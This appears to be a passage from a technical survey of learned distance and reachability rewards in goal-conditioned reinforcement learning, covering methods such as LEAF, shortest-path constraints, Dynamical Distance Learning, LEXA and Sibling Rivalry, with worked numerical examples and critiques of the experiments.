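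To reach a goal, the system finds the nodes that best match the current view and the goal picture, and computes the shortest path between them. It then picks the furthest node on this path, up to seven nodes ahead, that the classifier scores above 0.95 against the current view. A second network, trained to predict which action the random agent took between two nearby views, steers the agent towards that node. The system repeats this as the agent moves.

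In seven unseen mazes, with 96 trials in each, the agent reached the goal within the time limit in every trial. The best of four agents trained by reinforcement learning succeeded in 33.9% of trials. In one validation maze, the links between different parts of the video shortened the average path to the goal from 990 steps to 155, and removing them cut the success rate from 100% to 50%.

Wrong links are dangerous because a search for the shortest path favours anything that looks like a shortcut. The system keeps every fourth image of the video, which gives about 2,600 nodes and 3.4 million pairs. If the classifier wrongly linked one pair in a thousand, it would create about 3,400 false links. To prevent this, the system adds only about 2,000 links and bases each on the median score over a run of neighbouring images. When the experimenters replaced the classifier with a direct comparison of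 pixels, most links joined distant places and success fell to 10% or less.

The length of the path through the graph could serve as a graded reward, since it decreases with each node the agent passes. But the graph contains only places that appear in the video, so whoever recorded the video must already have found the goal. Savinov, Dosovitskiy and Koltun also tried videos recorded by their reinforcement learning agents, and success stayed between 91% and 94% in three mazes. They could do this only in simple mazes, where those agents could reach every goal by themselves.

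### Making k an input

*Dynamics-Aware Latent Space Reachability for Exploration in Temporally-Extended Tasks* (Bharadhwaj, Garg and Shkurti, 2020) introduces LEAF, a method that trains one network to predict whether an agent can get from one state to another in k steps, for every k. An image encoder first compresses each camera image into a short list of numbers, the latent state. The reachability network processes the two latent states with the same small network and k with another, then combines the results to make its prediction.

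Each recorded pair of states provides labels for many values of k. A pair n steps apart is a positive example for k if n is below k, and a negative example if n is above αk, where α is between 1.2 and 1.5. (The paper prints the two inequalities reversed, which contradicts its description of the output.) With α = 1.25, a pair 12 steps apart is positive for k = 20, negative for k = 8 and unused for k = 10.

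Such a network could solve the saturation problem. At 40 steps away, its output should change from 0 to 1 at about k = 40, and at 39 steps away, at about k = 39. The value of k at which the output passes one half therefore estimates the distance.

LEAF instead uses the network to decide where exploration should begin. It samples many latent states and looks for a number of steps, k, such that the network classifies at least 80% of them as reachable from the start within k steps. The formula does not specify which k to use if several qualify, but the smallest is the sensible choice, because any state reachable within 10 steps is also reachable within 11. The frontier is the set of states reachable in k steps but no fewer. The agent picks the frontier state closest to the goal in latent space, goes there without random variation in its actions, and only then explores towards the goal.

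This keeps the agent from wasting its random steps near the start. A 100-step random walk on a plane typically ends about 10 steps from where it began, while an agent that walks straight for 50 steps and then wanders for 50 typically ends about 50 steps away. The agent must already be able to reach the frontier reliably, so LEAF uses the frontier only after the first quarter of training and lengthens the episodes gradually.

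Bharadhwaj and colleagues compared LEAF with Skew-Fit, which practises on varied goals, and with a version of Go-Explore, which returns to a previously visited state and explores from there. They report an average improvement over such baselines of 30% in the abstract and 20% in the introduction, based on three runs per method. LEAF had a clear lead when a simulated arm had to push a puck to one place and move its hand to another, but its lead over Skew-Fit on an easier task was not statistically significant. A real arm succeeded in putting a peg in a hole with LEAF but not with Go-Explore.

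These results provide little evidence about reachability as a reward, because the reward in most of the simulated tasks was minus the straight-line distance between latent states. For the peg, it was minus the measured distance to the hole, with penalties for contact and collision. *Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Disentanglement-based Reachability Planning* (2023) similarly uses its classifier to check that successive subgoals are within reach of each other and to provide a novelty bonus, while the goal reward comes from a distance between learned representations. *TLDR* (2024) provides more direct evidence for a graded reward. Its agents, rewarded according to a learned temporal distance, outperformed agents that learned from a sparse goal reward with HER.

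### Penalising detours

Saturation does not matter if the classifier only compares states that are close together. In *Shortest-Path Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Sparse Reward Tasks*, Sohn, Lee and colleagues (2021) compare the agent's current state with its state k steps earlier. If the agent could have got from the earlier state to the current one in fewer than k steps, it took a detour and receives a penalty.

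The idea behind this cost is the k-step shortest-path constraint. A policy satisfies it if every stretch of its path up to k steps long is a shortest path between its two ends, ignoring stretches on which the agent collects a reward. The exception is necessary because a detour to pick up a reward may be worthwhile. In its basic form, the cost at time t is

cₜ = R(sₜ₋ₖ, sₜ) if the agent received no reward in the last k steps, and 0 otherwise,

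where R is a reachability network trained to recognise journeys of fewer than k steps. The agent maximises the task reward minus λcₜ, where λ is a positive constant. With k = 5, an agent that walks five cells down a corridor pays nothing. One that walks three cells forward and two back is only one cell from where it was, so it pays. In practice, the method allows a little slack by looking back slightly more than k steps, so that small errors in the network do less harm.

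An optimal policy satisfies the constraint because any policy that takes a detour between two states could increase its discounted return by taking the shorter route, which brings the same rewards sooner. If the network is perfect, an optimal policy therefore never incurs the penalty. Other policies incur a penalty of zero or more, so no choice of λ can make one of them score higher than an optimal policy.

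The proof requires that the rewards ahead be worth having, since an agent facing an unavoidable penalty does best to delay it. The shorter route must also lead to the same next reward with the same probability. Suppose a two-step path along a ledge leads to a goal worth 1, but the agent falls off half the time, while a safe path takes ten steps. With γ = 0.99, the safe path is worth about 0.91 and the ledge about 0.50. Sohn and colleagues average path lengths only over attempts that succeed, so they count the ledge as two steps, and a constraint with k = 10 would forbid the better path.

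Another condition is that the optimal policy never visits the same state twice. Sohn and colleagues consider this true of DMLab, although the agent repeatedly returns to the same goal in its goal-finding mazes.

In a small four-room grid, an agent with four actions has 268 million possible 14-step action sequences, and with k = 3 as few as 24 of them satisfied the constraint. The penalty also encourages exploration without measuring novelty. An agent trained with the penalty but no task reward learned to walk in a straight line through one room after another, while a random agent stayed in the first few rooms.

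The method (SPRL) learned faster than PPO, ICM and Episodic Curiosity on all four MiniGrid tasks and all three DMLab tasks. It also did better than the DMLab grid oracle. It led on five of six Atari games, all but Ms. Pacman, where rewards are frequent. On simulated robot-arm tasks, it led on three of four and tied on the easiest. Each comparison used only four to six runs. In DMLab, the experimenters tuned SPRL on the test tasks but used settings from earlier work for the other methods, which may account for part of its lead.

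The DMLab version of SPRL is closer to Episodic Curiosity than one would expect from the theory. It compares the current view with the 200 views from 11 to 210 steps earlier and takes the 90th percentile of the scores as its similarity S. The penalty, −λS, is Episodic Curiosity's bonus α(β − S) with β = 0. Because these episodes have a fixed length, the value of β doesn't affect which policy is best. The main differences are that SPRL's memory holds the recent past instead of a selection of novel views, and that SPRL switches the penalty off for a while after a reward.

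A larger k excludes more paths in theory, but k = 10 worked better than k = 30 in DMLab. A half-trained agent rarely moves in a straight line for 30 steps, so it is penalized almost all the time and learns little from the penalty. The same saturation affects a goal classifier when k is too large.

### False positives and false negatives at the goal

Researchers also use classifiers to decide whether the agent has reached its goal. A k-step classifier used this way produces false positives by design, since with k = 5 it treats a state five steps away as the goal. In *Reinforcement Learning without Ground-Truth State*, Lin, Baweja and Held (2019) studied how learning is affected by false positives, which reward the agent in states that are not the goal, and by false negatives, which give it no reward at the goal.

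They argue that false positives do more harm because the agent learns to return to states that wrongly give a reward. After a false negative, it can still learn from other goal states that are correctly rewarded. They tested this on a simulated arm reaching for a target, flipping some rewards at random. The arm still learned with a very high rate of false negatives, but its performance dropped sharply as the rate of false positives rose.

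Random flips don't fully capture this argument. With rewards of 1 at the goal and −1 elsewhere, flipping a fraction p of either kind narrows the gap between their averages from 2 to 2(1 − p). The difference in the experiment probably arises because an untrained arm spends nearly all its time away from the target, so false positives affect most of its experience, while false negatives affect only its rare successes.

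A trained classifier tends to repeat its mistakes in the same states, which makes false positives worse. Suppose the agent earns 1 for every step it spends in an apparent goal state, with γ = 0.95. If the real goal is 20 steps away, reaching it and staying there is worth about 7.5. A state 3 steps away that the classifier mistakes for the goal is worth about 18, so the agent goes there instead. If the classifier's only error is to miss the nearest part of the goal area, and the agent must take 22 steps, the total falls to 6.8 but the agent still reaches the goal.

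Lin and colleagues took this to its limit with a reward that is positive only if the camera image exactly matches the goal image. This rules out false positives, but the robot would almost never receive the reward because no two real images are identical. They solved this problem with hindsight relabelling. In 45% of training examples, they replaced the goal with the image the robot saw next, which always gives a positive reward. In another 45%, they used a later image from the same episode. They also discarded examples whose estimated return was so high that the robot had probably reached the goal already.

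Lin and colleagues proved that requiring an exact match makes a fully trained agent take at most d extra steps, where d is the largest number of steps between any two states that count as the goal. The harm from a false positive has no similar bound. In simulation, robots trained with this reward did nearly as well as robots rewarded according to the true state. On a rope-pushing task, rewards based on learned image representations failed, which they attribute to agents exploiting states that scored highly without being the goal. Each experiment used only two runs.

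False negatives still harm learning. When Lin and colleagues trained a real robot arm without balancing and filtering the examples, its learning eventually diverged. They attribute this to the many negative rewards, a large share of which were false. *TinyV* (2025) shows that false negatives also slow learning when language models train on reasoning problems. In *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024) compared the two kinds of error in game-playing agents that follow written instructions, and again found that false positives reduced the final score more than false negatives did.

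## Regressing the number of steps between states: Dynamical Distance Learning, 2019

A reachability classifier predicts only whether a goal is within k steps, so it doesn't distinguish 30 steps from 40 if both are within k. In Dynamical Distance Learning (DDL), Hartikainen and colleagues train a network to predict the number of steps instead. No one has to label the data, because any recording of the agent shows how many steps it took from each state to every later one. But the network can learn the distance to a goal only from recordings in which the agent reached that goal.

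### Two alternating steps

DDL alternates between learning the distance and improving the policy. To learn the distance, the agent runs its current policy and records its trajectories. The training procedure picks a random moment i in one trajectory and a random moment j between i and the end. The network d sees the two states and learns to predict j − i by minimising

½ E[(d(sᵢ, sⱼ) − (j − i))²].

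For states 20 and 32 of a trajectory, the target is 12. The average minimizes the squared error, so the network learns the average number of steps the policy took between two states when it visited both.

To improve the policy, DDL picks a goal g from the states the agent has recently visited and trains the policy to minimise

E[d(s₀, g) + γ d(s₁, g) + γ² d(s₂, g) + …].

This is an absolute reward, with the negative distance as the score. SAC optimises the policy on this reward. The improved policy then produces new trajectories, and the cycle repeats.

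Choosing a goal the agent has already reached is useful because the network's output is unreliable for states unlike its training data. The agent can still improve, since it may have reached the goal only once, by luck or by a slow route. Once it can get there reliably, random variations in its actions take it to places further away.

Finite trajectories make the learned distances too short. Suppose the policy takes 5 steps from s to g half the time and 50 steps otherwise, so the true average is 27.5. If trajectories last 100 steps and the agent usually visits s at about step 60, the 50-step trips run past the end and never become training pairs. The network then learns a distance of about 5. Hartikainen and colleagues acknowledged this bias but did not find it a major limitation, since it is smaller for shorter distances.

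The loss also counts every later visit to a state, not just the first. If a robot holds still at the goal for the last 20 steps of an episode, the pairs from that stretch consist of nearly identical states up to 20 steps apart, about 5 on average. The goal's distance to itself is then about 5 instead of zero. States on the way to the goal get longer distances too, so the reward still points towards the goal.

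### The risky path

Hartikainen and colleagues give an example where the learned distance is badly misleading. Two routes lead from the start to the goal. The short route has one intermediate state, from which the agent reaches the goal with probability p and otherwise falls into a trap it can never leave. The long route has two intermediate states and always leads to the goal.

Successful trips along the short route take 2 steps. Failed trips never produce a training pair that ends at the goal, so they don't enter the average. The distance by the short route is therefore 2 whether p is 0.99 or 0.01, while the distance by the long route is 3. An agent that minimises this distance takes the short route even if trips along it fail 99 times in 100. Myers and colleagues' distance accounts for failures. With γ = 0.99 and p = 0.5, it is about 71 steps by the short route and 3 by the long one.

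In *Distributional Distance Classifiers for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, Akella (2023) calculates how much this mistake lowers the return in a similar example, where the risky route takes one step and the safe route two. The agent receives −1 for every step it spends away from the goal. With γ = 0.99 and p = 0.1, the return is −90.1 for the risky route and −1.99 for the safe one, and the gap grows without limit as γ approaches 1. Akella also shows that averaging over successes can break the triangle inequality. Two legs can average one step each while the whole journey averages more than two, because the average for the whole journey includes trips by a slower route.

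Hartikainen and colleagues were aware of the problem, so their agent minimises the distance accumulated along the way rather than greedily choosing the action with the smallest distance. An agent that ends up far from the goal adds a large distance to its total at every step, which should make the risky route unattractive.

Whether the repair works depends on what happens after a failure. The table gives each route's discounted cost in the original example, excluding the start, which both routes share. The discount factor is 0.99, and the short route succeeds with probability 0.9.

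| After a failure | Short route | Long route |
|---|---|---|
| The agent pays 3 per step for ever | 30.4 | 2.96 |
| The agent pays 0.1 per step for ever | 1.97 | 2.96 |
| The episode ends | 0.99 | 2.96 |

In the first case the agent correctly takes the long route. Any penalty above about 0.2 per step would be enough, provided it continues forever. But DDL doesn't guarantee such a penalty. No trajectory leads from the trap to the goal, so the training data contains no pair linking them, and the network has to extrapolate the distance from other states. If the trap looks like the goal, the estimate may be close to zero.

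If the episode ends at the trap, the penalty stops. The short route then has a penalty of 0.99 for every value of p, so the agent prefers it even when it almost always fails. The corridor example had the same flaw, because an agent whose reward was minus its distance could gain by crashing.

The DDL paper argues in an appendix that accumulated distance leads to the correct behaviour in this example. But the argument assumes that every trajectory reaches the goal, which excludes the failure that caused the problem.

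The argument does establish that the agent avoids slow successes. With little discounting, a trip of n steps accumulates a penalty of n + (n − 1) + … + 1 = n(n + 1)/2, so one long trip is penalized more than several short ones with the same total length. Suppose one route takes 2 steps half the time and 10 steps otherwise, an average of 6, and another always takes 7. Their average penalties are 29 and 28, so the agent prefers the predictable route although it is slower on average.

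### Convergence to shortest paths

The accumulated distance is better justified when the environment is deterministic. Let π′ be the best policy when the reward is the negative of policy π's distance to the goal. Hartikainen and colleagues prove that, in a deterministic environment, π′ reaches the goal from every state in no more steps than π. They also prove that if there is no state from which π′ is faster, π already takes the shortest paths. Alternating between estimating the policy's distances and optimizing the policy for the resulting reward therefore improves the policy until it takes the shortest path from every state.

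For example, suppose the agent takes 8 steps to reach the goal because it walks round a pillar, but its first step could instead take it to a place from which it needs only 3 more. Ignoring discounting, the distances to the goal after the first step sum to 7 + 6 + … + 1 = 28 on the old route and 3 + 2 + 1 = 6 on the new one. The next policy therefore takes the shortcut and arrives in 4 steps.

The proof assumes exact distances and a policy trained to its optimum in each round, whereas the actual algorithm alternates between learning distances and training the policy, with a limited number of updates to each. The proof also assumes that the current policy reaches the goal from the states in question, so it doesn't explain how the agent gets there the first time. Hartikainen and colleagues write that the dynamics were deterministic in all their experiments because the simulator is deterministic,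 but they also used a real robot hand, whose motors and contacts are never perfectly repeatable.

### The valve experiment

The hand has nine joints and had to turn a valve by 180 degrees. The policy took only 32-by-32-pixel colour images as input and never received the true reward. Instead, after every 10,000 steps, a human operator looked at the current goal and the final images of the ten most recent attempts, and picked the image closest to the desired result as the next goal. Ten such choices, all in the first four hours, were enough for the hand to learn the task in eight hours.

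Dynamical Distance Learning performed about as well as SAC with a hand-designed reward based on the true state. It also matched VICE, which trains a classifier to recognise success and required the operator to arrange the scene and photograph 20 examples of the finished task. Since the operator kept moving the goal to the best result so far, the hand never had to make the full 180-degree turn at once.

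Two comparisons in a simulated version of the task test whether regression was responsible. The first replaces regression with temporal-difference (TD) learning, of which Q-learning is one form. TD learning moves d(s, g) towards 1 + d(s′, g), where s′ is the state that follows s. As *Search on the Replay Buffer* (2019) describes, if the reward is −1 per step and the episode ends at the goal, a state's value under the best policy is minus its shortest-path distance to the goal.

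With everything else unchanged, the TD version failed to learn the task from either images or the joint and valve positions. The second comparison used HER, with a reward of −1 for each step before the goal and the same human choices as goals. HER learned from the positions but not from images, while DDL learned from both. This is a hard setting for HER because its goals are normally short descriptions, such as an object's three coordinates, and here the goal was a full image of 3,072 numbers.

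Regression uses actual step counts as targets, so a bad estimate for one state does not spread to the targets for others. But it can't join trajectories. If the agent has gone from A to B in one episode and from B to C in another, no training pair leads from A to C. TD learning can add the two distances, and it can also learn about the best route from old data. Regression estimates how many steps the recorded policy took, so DDL needs fresh trajectories whenever the policy changes.

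The two approaches can be combined. *Directed Temporal Representations for Offline Visual Control* (2026) trains on actual step counts over short ranges and uses TD-style targets for distant goals. In one test, its distances had a rank correlation of 0.845 with recorded gaps of 1 to 100 steps. They fell after 81% of recorded steps towards the goal, so a reward based on that change would have had the wrong sign, or been zero, at about one step in five. The 2019 result shows that one TD method failed on one task, not that TD learning is unsuitable for distances.

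### Choosing the most distant state as the goal

DDL can also run without a person. The agent picks the recently visited state with the greatest learned distance from its start, learns to reach it, and repeats. Like LEAF's frontier, a distant goal keeps the agent from taking its random actions near the start. If the agent finds a shortcut to the goal, the goal's learned distance shrinks and another state replaces it as the goal.

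In simulation, this taught a one-legged hopper, a two-legged runner and a four-legged ant to travel further than DIAYN did, a method that rewards the agent for learning skills that differ from one another. Hartikainen and colleagues concede that measuring distance travelled suits their method. The agent also learned to balance a double pendulum on a cart without any reward for balancing, because it could reach states many steps from the start only by keeping the pole up long enough for the episode to continue.

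The most distant state is not necessarily useful, and when a person knows what the agent should do, having them choose the goal a few times is more direct. Hartikainen and colleagues also trained the three walking robots with 100 simulated choices of goal. This approach outperformed the preference-learning method of Christiano and colleagues (2017), which received 750 comparisons, on every robot except the hopper. Part of the lead may come from SAC, which uses data more efficiently than the algorithm in the older method.

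### Whose behaviour the distance measures

A distance regressed from step counts depends on the policy that collected the data as well as on the environment. *Self-supervised Learning of Distance Functions for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Venkattaramanujam, Crawford and colleagues, 2019) studies what happens as that policy improves. It defines the distance between two states as half the average number of steps from one to the other and back. A network maps each state to a point so that the squared straight-line distance between two points approximates this number. The agent counts as having reached the goal when the learned distance to it falls below a threshold ε, at which point the agent receives a reward of 1 and the episode ends.

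As the agent gets faster, the region that counts as the goal grows. If ε is 6 steps, an agent that wanders and needs 3 steps to advance one cell succeeds within 2 cells of the goal. Once it walks straight and needs 1 step per cell, it succeeds within 6 cells, and on an open floor the target area is nine times as large. Episodes end at the edge of this area, so the agent gets no practice inside it and the distance estimates there don't improve. Venkattaramanujam and colleagues call this the expanding ε-sphere and observed it with a simulated ant in a maze.

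They avoid most of the growth by letting the agent act at random for a fixed number of steps after each episode and training the distance only on those steps. The random policy never changes, so its distances stay fairly stable. But it can take very long to reach a distant state, as in the 40-step corridor, so short random runs rarely include one and the network must extrapolate for distant goals.

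The two kinds of training data gave similar results in the experiments. The agent learned to reach positions in the maze about as well with a learned distance as with a hand-coded one. The experimenters scored success by true position, so an overly large success region would not have inflated the scores. *Adversarial Intrinsic Motivation for Reinforcement Learning* (2021) points out another limit, that the learned distance to a goal is useful only after the agent has visited that goal. DDL has the same limit and avoids it by choosing goals from the agent's experience.

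DDL's dependence on the policy is partly helpful. The reward reflects how long the agent would take to reach the goal with its present skills, so a state from which it can't yet get there efficiently counts as far away. But the reward for a given state changes during training, so a value estimate learned from earlier distances may be wrong for the current ones. A learned distance is also hard to reuse for another policy. Hartikainen and colleagues name the need for fresh data as one of the method's main limitations.

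### Imagined trajectories and pairs from different episodes

*Discovering and Achieving Goals via World Models* (Mendonca, Rybkin and colleagues, 2021) introduced LEXA, an agent that learns a model of its environment and practises in trajectories the model generates. LEXA also regresses the number of steps between states, but it trains its distance network on these imagined trajectories, so it can produce as much data from its latest policy as it needs without moving the robot. A separate exploration policy looks for states that the model can't yet predict, and these become goals.

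LEXA also labels pairs of states from different trajectories with the maximum distance. This gives the network a training target for a trap paired with a goal, which DDL lacks. Some of these labels are wrong, since two states from different trajectories may be one step apart. On tasks with a robot arm and two blocks, the agent learned more slowly without these pairs.

The table shows percentage success rates averaged over the test goals. The last row gives results for the same agent when it is rewarded for similarity between the model's internal representations of the current state and the goal.

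| Method | Kitchen | Blocks and bins | Four-legged poses | Two-legged poses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDL | 0 | 35.4 | 22.5 | 40.0 |
| LEXA, distance in steps | 37.5 | 69.4 | 31.4 | 36.7 |
| LEXA, similarity | 6.0 | 45.8 | 56.1 | 73.1 |

Mendonca and colleagues attribute DDL's low scores mainly to poor exploration, so the first two rows don't isolate the effect of the new distance. In the last two rows, which do compare rewards, distance in steps was much better when the robot had to move objects, because an arm can return to the right position in a few steps while moving a misplaced block back takes many. Similarity was better when the goal was a body pose, because the robot controls everything that matters in the image and similarity doesn't require learning a distance first.

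Researchers still use DDL's basic method. In *Learning from Demonstrations via Capability-Aware Goal Sampling*, Duan, Qiu and colleagues (2026) reward an agent with the negative of a distance predicted by a regression trained on imagined trajectories. They take the agent's goals from points in expert demonstrations that it can only just reach. Others have trained similar regressions directly on demonstrations or built them into large robot models.

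### Learning from failed attempts

Changing the data does not by itself give the network information about how often the agent fails. Akella explains why adding failures to the regression is difficult. The correct distance to an unreachable goal is infinite, which no network can usefully learn to output, and a trajectory that ends without reaching a goal does not prove that the agent would never have reached it.

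An alternative is to predict the whole distribution of step counts instead of the average. *Automatic Goal Generation using Dynamical Distance Learning* (2021) divides the possible distances into bins and trains a classifier to pick the right one, which it reports was simpler and more accurate than regression. *Distance Weighted Supervised Learning for Offline Interaction Data* (Hejna et al., 2023) uses such a distribution to approximate the shortest path in a fixed dataset without TD learning.

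However, bins alone do not solve the risky-path problem if their probabilities must add up to 1, because the classifier then predicts when the agent will arrive as if arrival were certain. Akella therefore gives each number of steps its own probability that the agent is at the goal at that moment. These probabilities need not add up to 1, so all of them can be low if an action almost never leads to the goal.

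Akella compared the approaches on three simulated robot-arm tasks. Agents that greedily followed a regressed distance learned to move the arm to a target but failed at both pushing tasks, where a badly pushed block can fall off the table. The version whose bin probabilities add up to 1 failed at all three tasks, while the one with separate probabilities solved all three. These results support the warning against acting greedily, but the experiments did not test DDL's accumulated distance.

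Survival analysis, a branch of statistics that deals with waiting times, offers another way to use failed attempts. If an attempt ends after 1,000 steps without reaching the goal, the time to the goal is unknown but longer than 1,000 steps, and statisticians call this observation censored. *Survival Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a network to predict, for each step, the chance that the agent reaches the goal at that step if it has not reached it earlier. Training on a successful attempt raises the predicted chance at the step when the agent arrived, and training on a censored one lowers the chances at all the steps it covers.

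*ChronoSRL* (Bohlinger and Peters, 2026) combines this with a regressed distance. The paper compares two actions that both take exactly 200 steps when they succeed, but one succeeds 90% of the time and the other 10%. The regression gives both the same distance. With γ = 0.999 and a limit of 1,000 steps, the survival estimate gives expected discounted waits of about 226 steps for the first and 587 for the second, so the agent prefers the more reliable action.

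ChronoSRL uses the learned distance only to help its network learn a good representation. It chooses actions using the predicted arrival times and the predicted time spent at the goal. In the hardest of four ant mazes, the learned distances had a rank correlation of 0.93 with the number of steps the ant actually needed, but a policy that followed the distance alone did not learn at all. Accurate distances for successful trips are evidently not enough for choosing actions. As in Dynamical Distance Learning, the distances describe what the agent can currently do, not the shortest possible paths.

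Episodes that end in failure also cause problems for methods that don't predict distance. *Arrive and Survive* (Li, Duan and colleagues, 2026) studies contrastive reinforcement learning, which trains a network to distinguish states the agent later reached from random ones. The usual procedure samples these later states only from before the failure and weights short and long trajectories equally. With γ = 0.99, the 10 steps before a robot falls make up only about 10% of its discounted future, so the procedure overweights them about tenfold.

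Robots trained this way ran to the goal and fell over just after reaching it. Li and colleagues corrected the weights and trained a second network to predict how much of the future the robot would survive. This network learned only from the signal that an episode had ended in failure. Their robots spent much more time at the goal than before in nine of twelve navigation and walking tasks, and at least as much in the other three.

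## When distance to the goal traps the agent: the Sibling Rivalry experiments, 2019

Dynamical Distance Learning uses the agent's own trajectories to learn a distance. In many tasks, the designer already supplies one by counting an attempt as a success when the agent ends within some radius of the goal. The straight-line distance in that test can also serve as a dense reward. Trott, Zheng and colleagues (2019), in *Keeping Your Distance*, showed that this reward can keep an agent from ever reaching the goal, and proposed a remedy called Sibling Rivalry.

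### How a dead end captures the agent

In most of the Sibling Rivalry experiments, the agent receives a reward only at the end of the episode. The reward is 1 if the final state s is within a radius δ of the goal g, and −d(s, g) otherwise, where d is the distance. Reaching the goal is still the best outcome, since every failure earns a negative reward, but an agent that learns by small improvements may never discover it.

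The simplest example is a warped circular track. The agent moves along it for five steps, and its reward depends on where it stops. The track bends so that one point is closer to the goal, in a straight line, than the points on either side. During training, the agent's final positions gather around that point and stay there. Stopping there is a local optimum, because small changes in behaviour only make the result worse, even though a much better behaviour exists.

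At first the agent stops at random places. Stops near the dead end score better than the rest, so training makes the agent go there more often. Once it nearly always stops there, any small variation ends farther from the goal and scores worse, so training suppresses the variation. To reach the goal, the agent would have to make a long series of moves away from it, and it gets no credit for making only some of them.

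When Trott and colleagues added a hand-made bonus for avoiding that one point, the agent quickly learned to reach the goal. In a larger maze, the designer would have to know where all the dead ends are.

### Paired rollouts and anti-goals

Sibling Rivalry estimates the location of the dead ends from the agent's behaviour. It runs the current policy twice from the same start and with the same goal, which gives two "sibling" rollouts (a rollout is one complete episode). Each rollout's reward treats the other's final state as an anti-goal ḡ, a place to avoid:

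r′ = 1 if d(s, g) ≤ δ, and otherwise min[0, −d(s, g) + d(s, ḡ)].

A failed rollout gets a higher reward for ending closer to the goal and farther from where its sibling ended, up to a maximum of 0.

Suppose a U-shaped maze has its start at (0, 0) and its goal at (0, 2), with a wall between them. The only route is a corridor that runs out to x = 10, turns, and comes back. One rollout stays at the start, 2 units from the goal. Its sibling ends at (6, 0), which is 6.32 units from the goal and 6 units from where the first ended. The plain distance reward gives them −2 and −6.32. Sibling Rivalry adds the distance between the two endpoints to the second rollout's reward, making it −6.32 + 6 = −0.32.

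The table shows what a rollout receives for different final positions when its sibling ended at the start.

| Final position | Distance to goal | Distance to sibling | Plain distance reward | Sibling Rivalry reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0), the dead end | 2 | 0 | −2 | −2 |
| (3, 0) | 3.61 | 3 | −3.61 | −0.61 |
| (6, 0) | 6.32 | 6 | −6.32 | −0.32 |
| (6, 2), past the turn | 6 | 6.32 | −6 | 0 |
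| (0, 2), the goal | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Under the plain reward, moving down the corridor makes things steadily worse until the turn. Under Sibling Rivalry, it makes them steadily better.

Training on both rollouts with the new reward would still make the dead end more attractive. The rollout that stayed at the start also gets credit for the separation, so it receives min[0, −2 + 6] = 0, more than its sibling's −0.32. Because both rewards include the same separation, the rollout closer to the goal never scores below the farther one.

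Sibling Rivalry therefore includes the closer rollout in the update only if it reached the goal or the two rollouts ended within a distance ε of each other. It always includes the farther rollout. A small ε favours exploration, and a large one lets the agent learn more from the rollouts that came closest to the goal. With the ε of 5 that Trott and colleagues used in their point maze, the update would omit the closer rollout in the example.

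As the agent improves, the reward approaches the sparse one. If one sibling rollout ends within δ of the goal, the distances from any other state to the goal and to that rollout's final state differ by at most δ. A failed rollout paired with a successful one therefore gets between −δ and 0, while the successful one gets 1. In the point maze, δ was 0.15, so such a failure could score no lower than −0.15.

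### Mazes

The point maze is a 10-by-10 square in which exactly one path joins any two cells. The agent knows its own coordinates and the goal's but can't see the walls, and it has 50 steps to reach the goal. Trott and colleagues ran each method five times. PPO with the distance reward never reached the goal, because it always learned to go to the end of a corridor at the top of the maze. With Sibling Rivalry, PPO found the goal in all five runs. With hindsight relabelling, the agent learned to reach it in only one run, and with ICM it found the goal only rarely.

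The other maze is U-shaped, and the agent is a simulated ant. A high-level policy picks a nearby target position every 20 steps, and a low-level policy moves the legs to get there. The distance reward failed again, while Sibling Rivalry found the goal in every run and ICM found it in two of five. Hindsight relabelling eventually found it in three but never became reliable. The experimenters made this maze harder than in earlier work by putting every goal at the far end. Goals spread throughout the maze would have let an agent practise on easy ones first, so the result provides little evidence about how the methods compare in that easier setting.

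### Building a picture and a structure

A distance reward can trap an agent even when reaching the goal never requires moving away from it. In the pixel-grid task, the agent walks around a 13-by-13 grid and switches cells on or off to reproduce a target picture. The distance is the number of cells that differ from the target. PPO with the distance reward never made progress, because the agent soon learned not to switch cells.

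Suppose the target has 10 cells on. An agent that changes nothing ends at a distance of 10. If it switches on one random cell, it picks a wrong one 159 times in 169, so the average distance rises to 10.88. Sibling Rivalry removes this penalty by adding the distance between paired rollouts to the reward. If the sibling changed nothing, switching on one cell makes that distance 1. A wrong cell then gets −11 + 1 = −10, the same as doing nothing, while a right cell gets −9 + 1 = −8. In this task the experimenters trained on both rollouts of every pair, so the improvement came from the reward formula, not from excluding rollouts.

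PPO learned the task with Sibling Rivalry, but hindsight relabelling also learned it quickly. DQN, a deep-learning version of Q-learning, gradually learned it from the plain distance, but only when it received the reward at every step. The local optimum in this task therefore depends on both the reward and the learning algorithm.

The largest test was a construction task in Minecraft. The agent saw the world in first person and had 100 steps to copy a structure of up to 34 blocks. Distance was the number of blocks that differed from the target. Here the agent received a difference reward, based on how much each placed block changed the distance. With the plain distance, it stopped placing blocks within about 1,000 episodes. With Sibling Rivalry, it learned to build accurately and often matched the target exactly. Trott and colleagues did not compare other exploration methods on this task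 because the runs took too long, so the experiment shows only that the method scales to a complicated environment.

### Costs and limits

Sibling Rivalry has to finish whole episodes before each update because the anti-goal is a final state. The experimenter must also be able to set the start and the goal so that two rollouts share them, which is easy in a simulator but can be laborious with a real robot. The starts may not have to match exactly. When the siblings started from different random places, the agent learned faster in the point maze than when they shared a start, and about equally fast on the pixel grid. The method also uses fresh rollouts from the current policy and discards some of them.

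In mazes, the agent's success depends heavily on ε. Trott and colleagues tried every whole number from 0 to 10 in the point maze. Low values made the agent explore too much and progress slowly, while high values sent it back to the corridor at the top. In U-shaped mazes, the range of good values shrank as the arms got longer. In the longest maze, almost every point was farther from the goal in a straight line than the dead end, and success required a carefully chosen ε. The designer no longer has to locate the dead ends but may have to search for a good ε.

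The review summary from NeurIPS (2019), which published the paper, calls the method simple and effective but notes concerns that it was somewhat heuristic and that its limits and the reasons it worked were unclear. The published appendices partly address these concerns with the tests of maze length and starting positions. They also compare the method with a grid oracle like the one in the Episodic Curiosity experiments. Sibling Rivalry solved the two mazes more consistently than the oracle but needed slightly more experience.

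### An exact distance in steps has no traps

Straight-line distance fails in the U-shaped maze because it ignores the wall. If each step covers one unit, the start is 22 steps from the goal and the point (6, 0) is 16 steps from it. Walking from the start to (6, 0) increases the agent's straight-line distance to the goal but reduces the number of steps left, so a reward based on steps would encourage that move.

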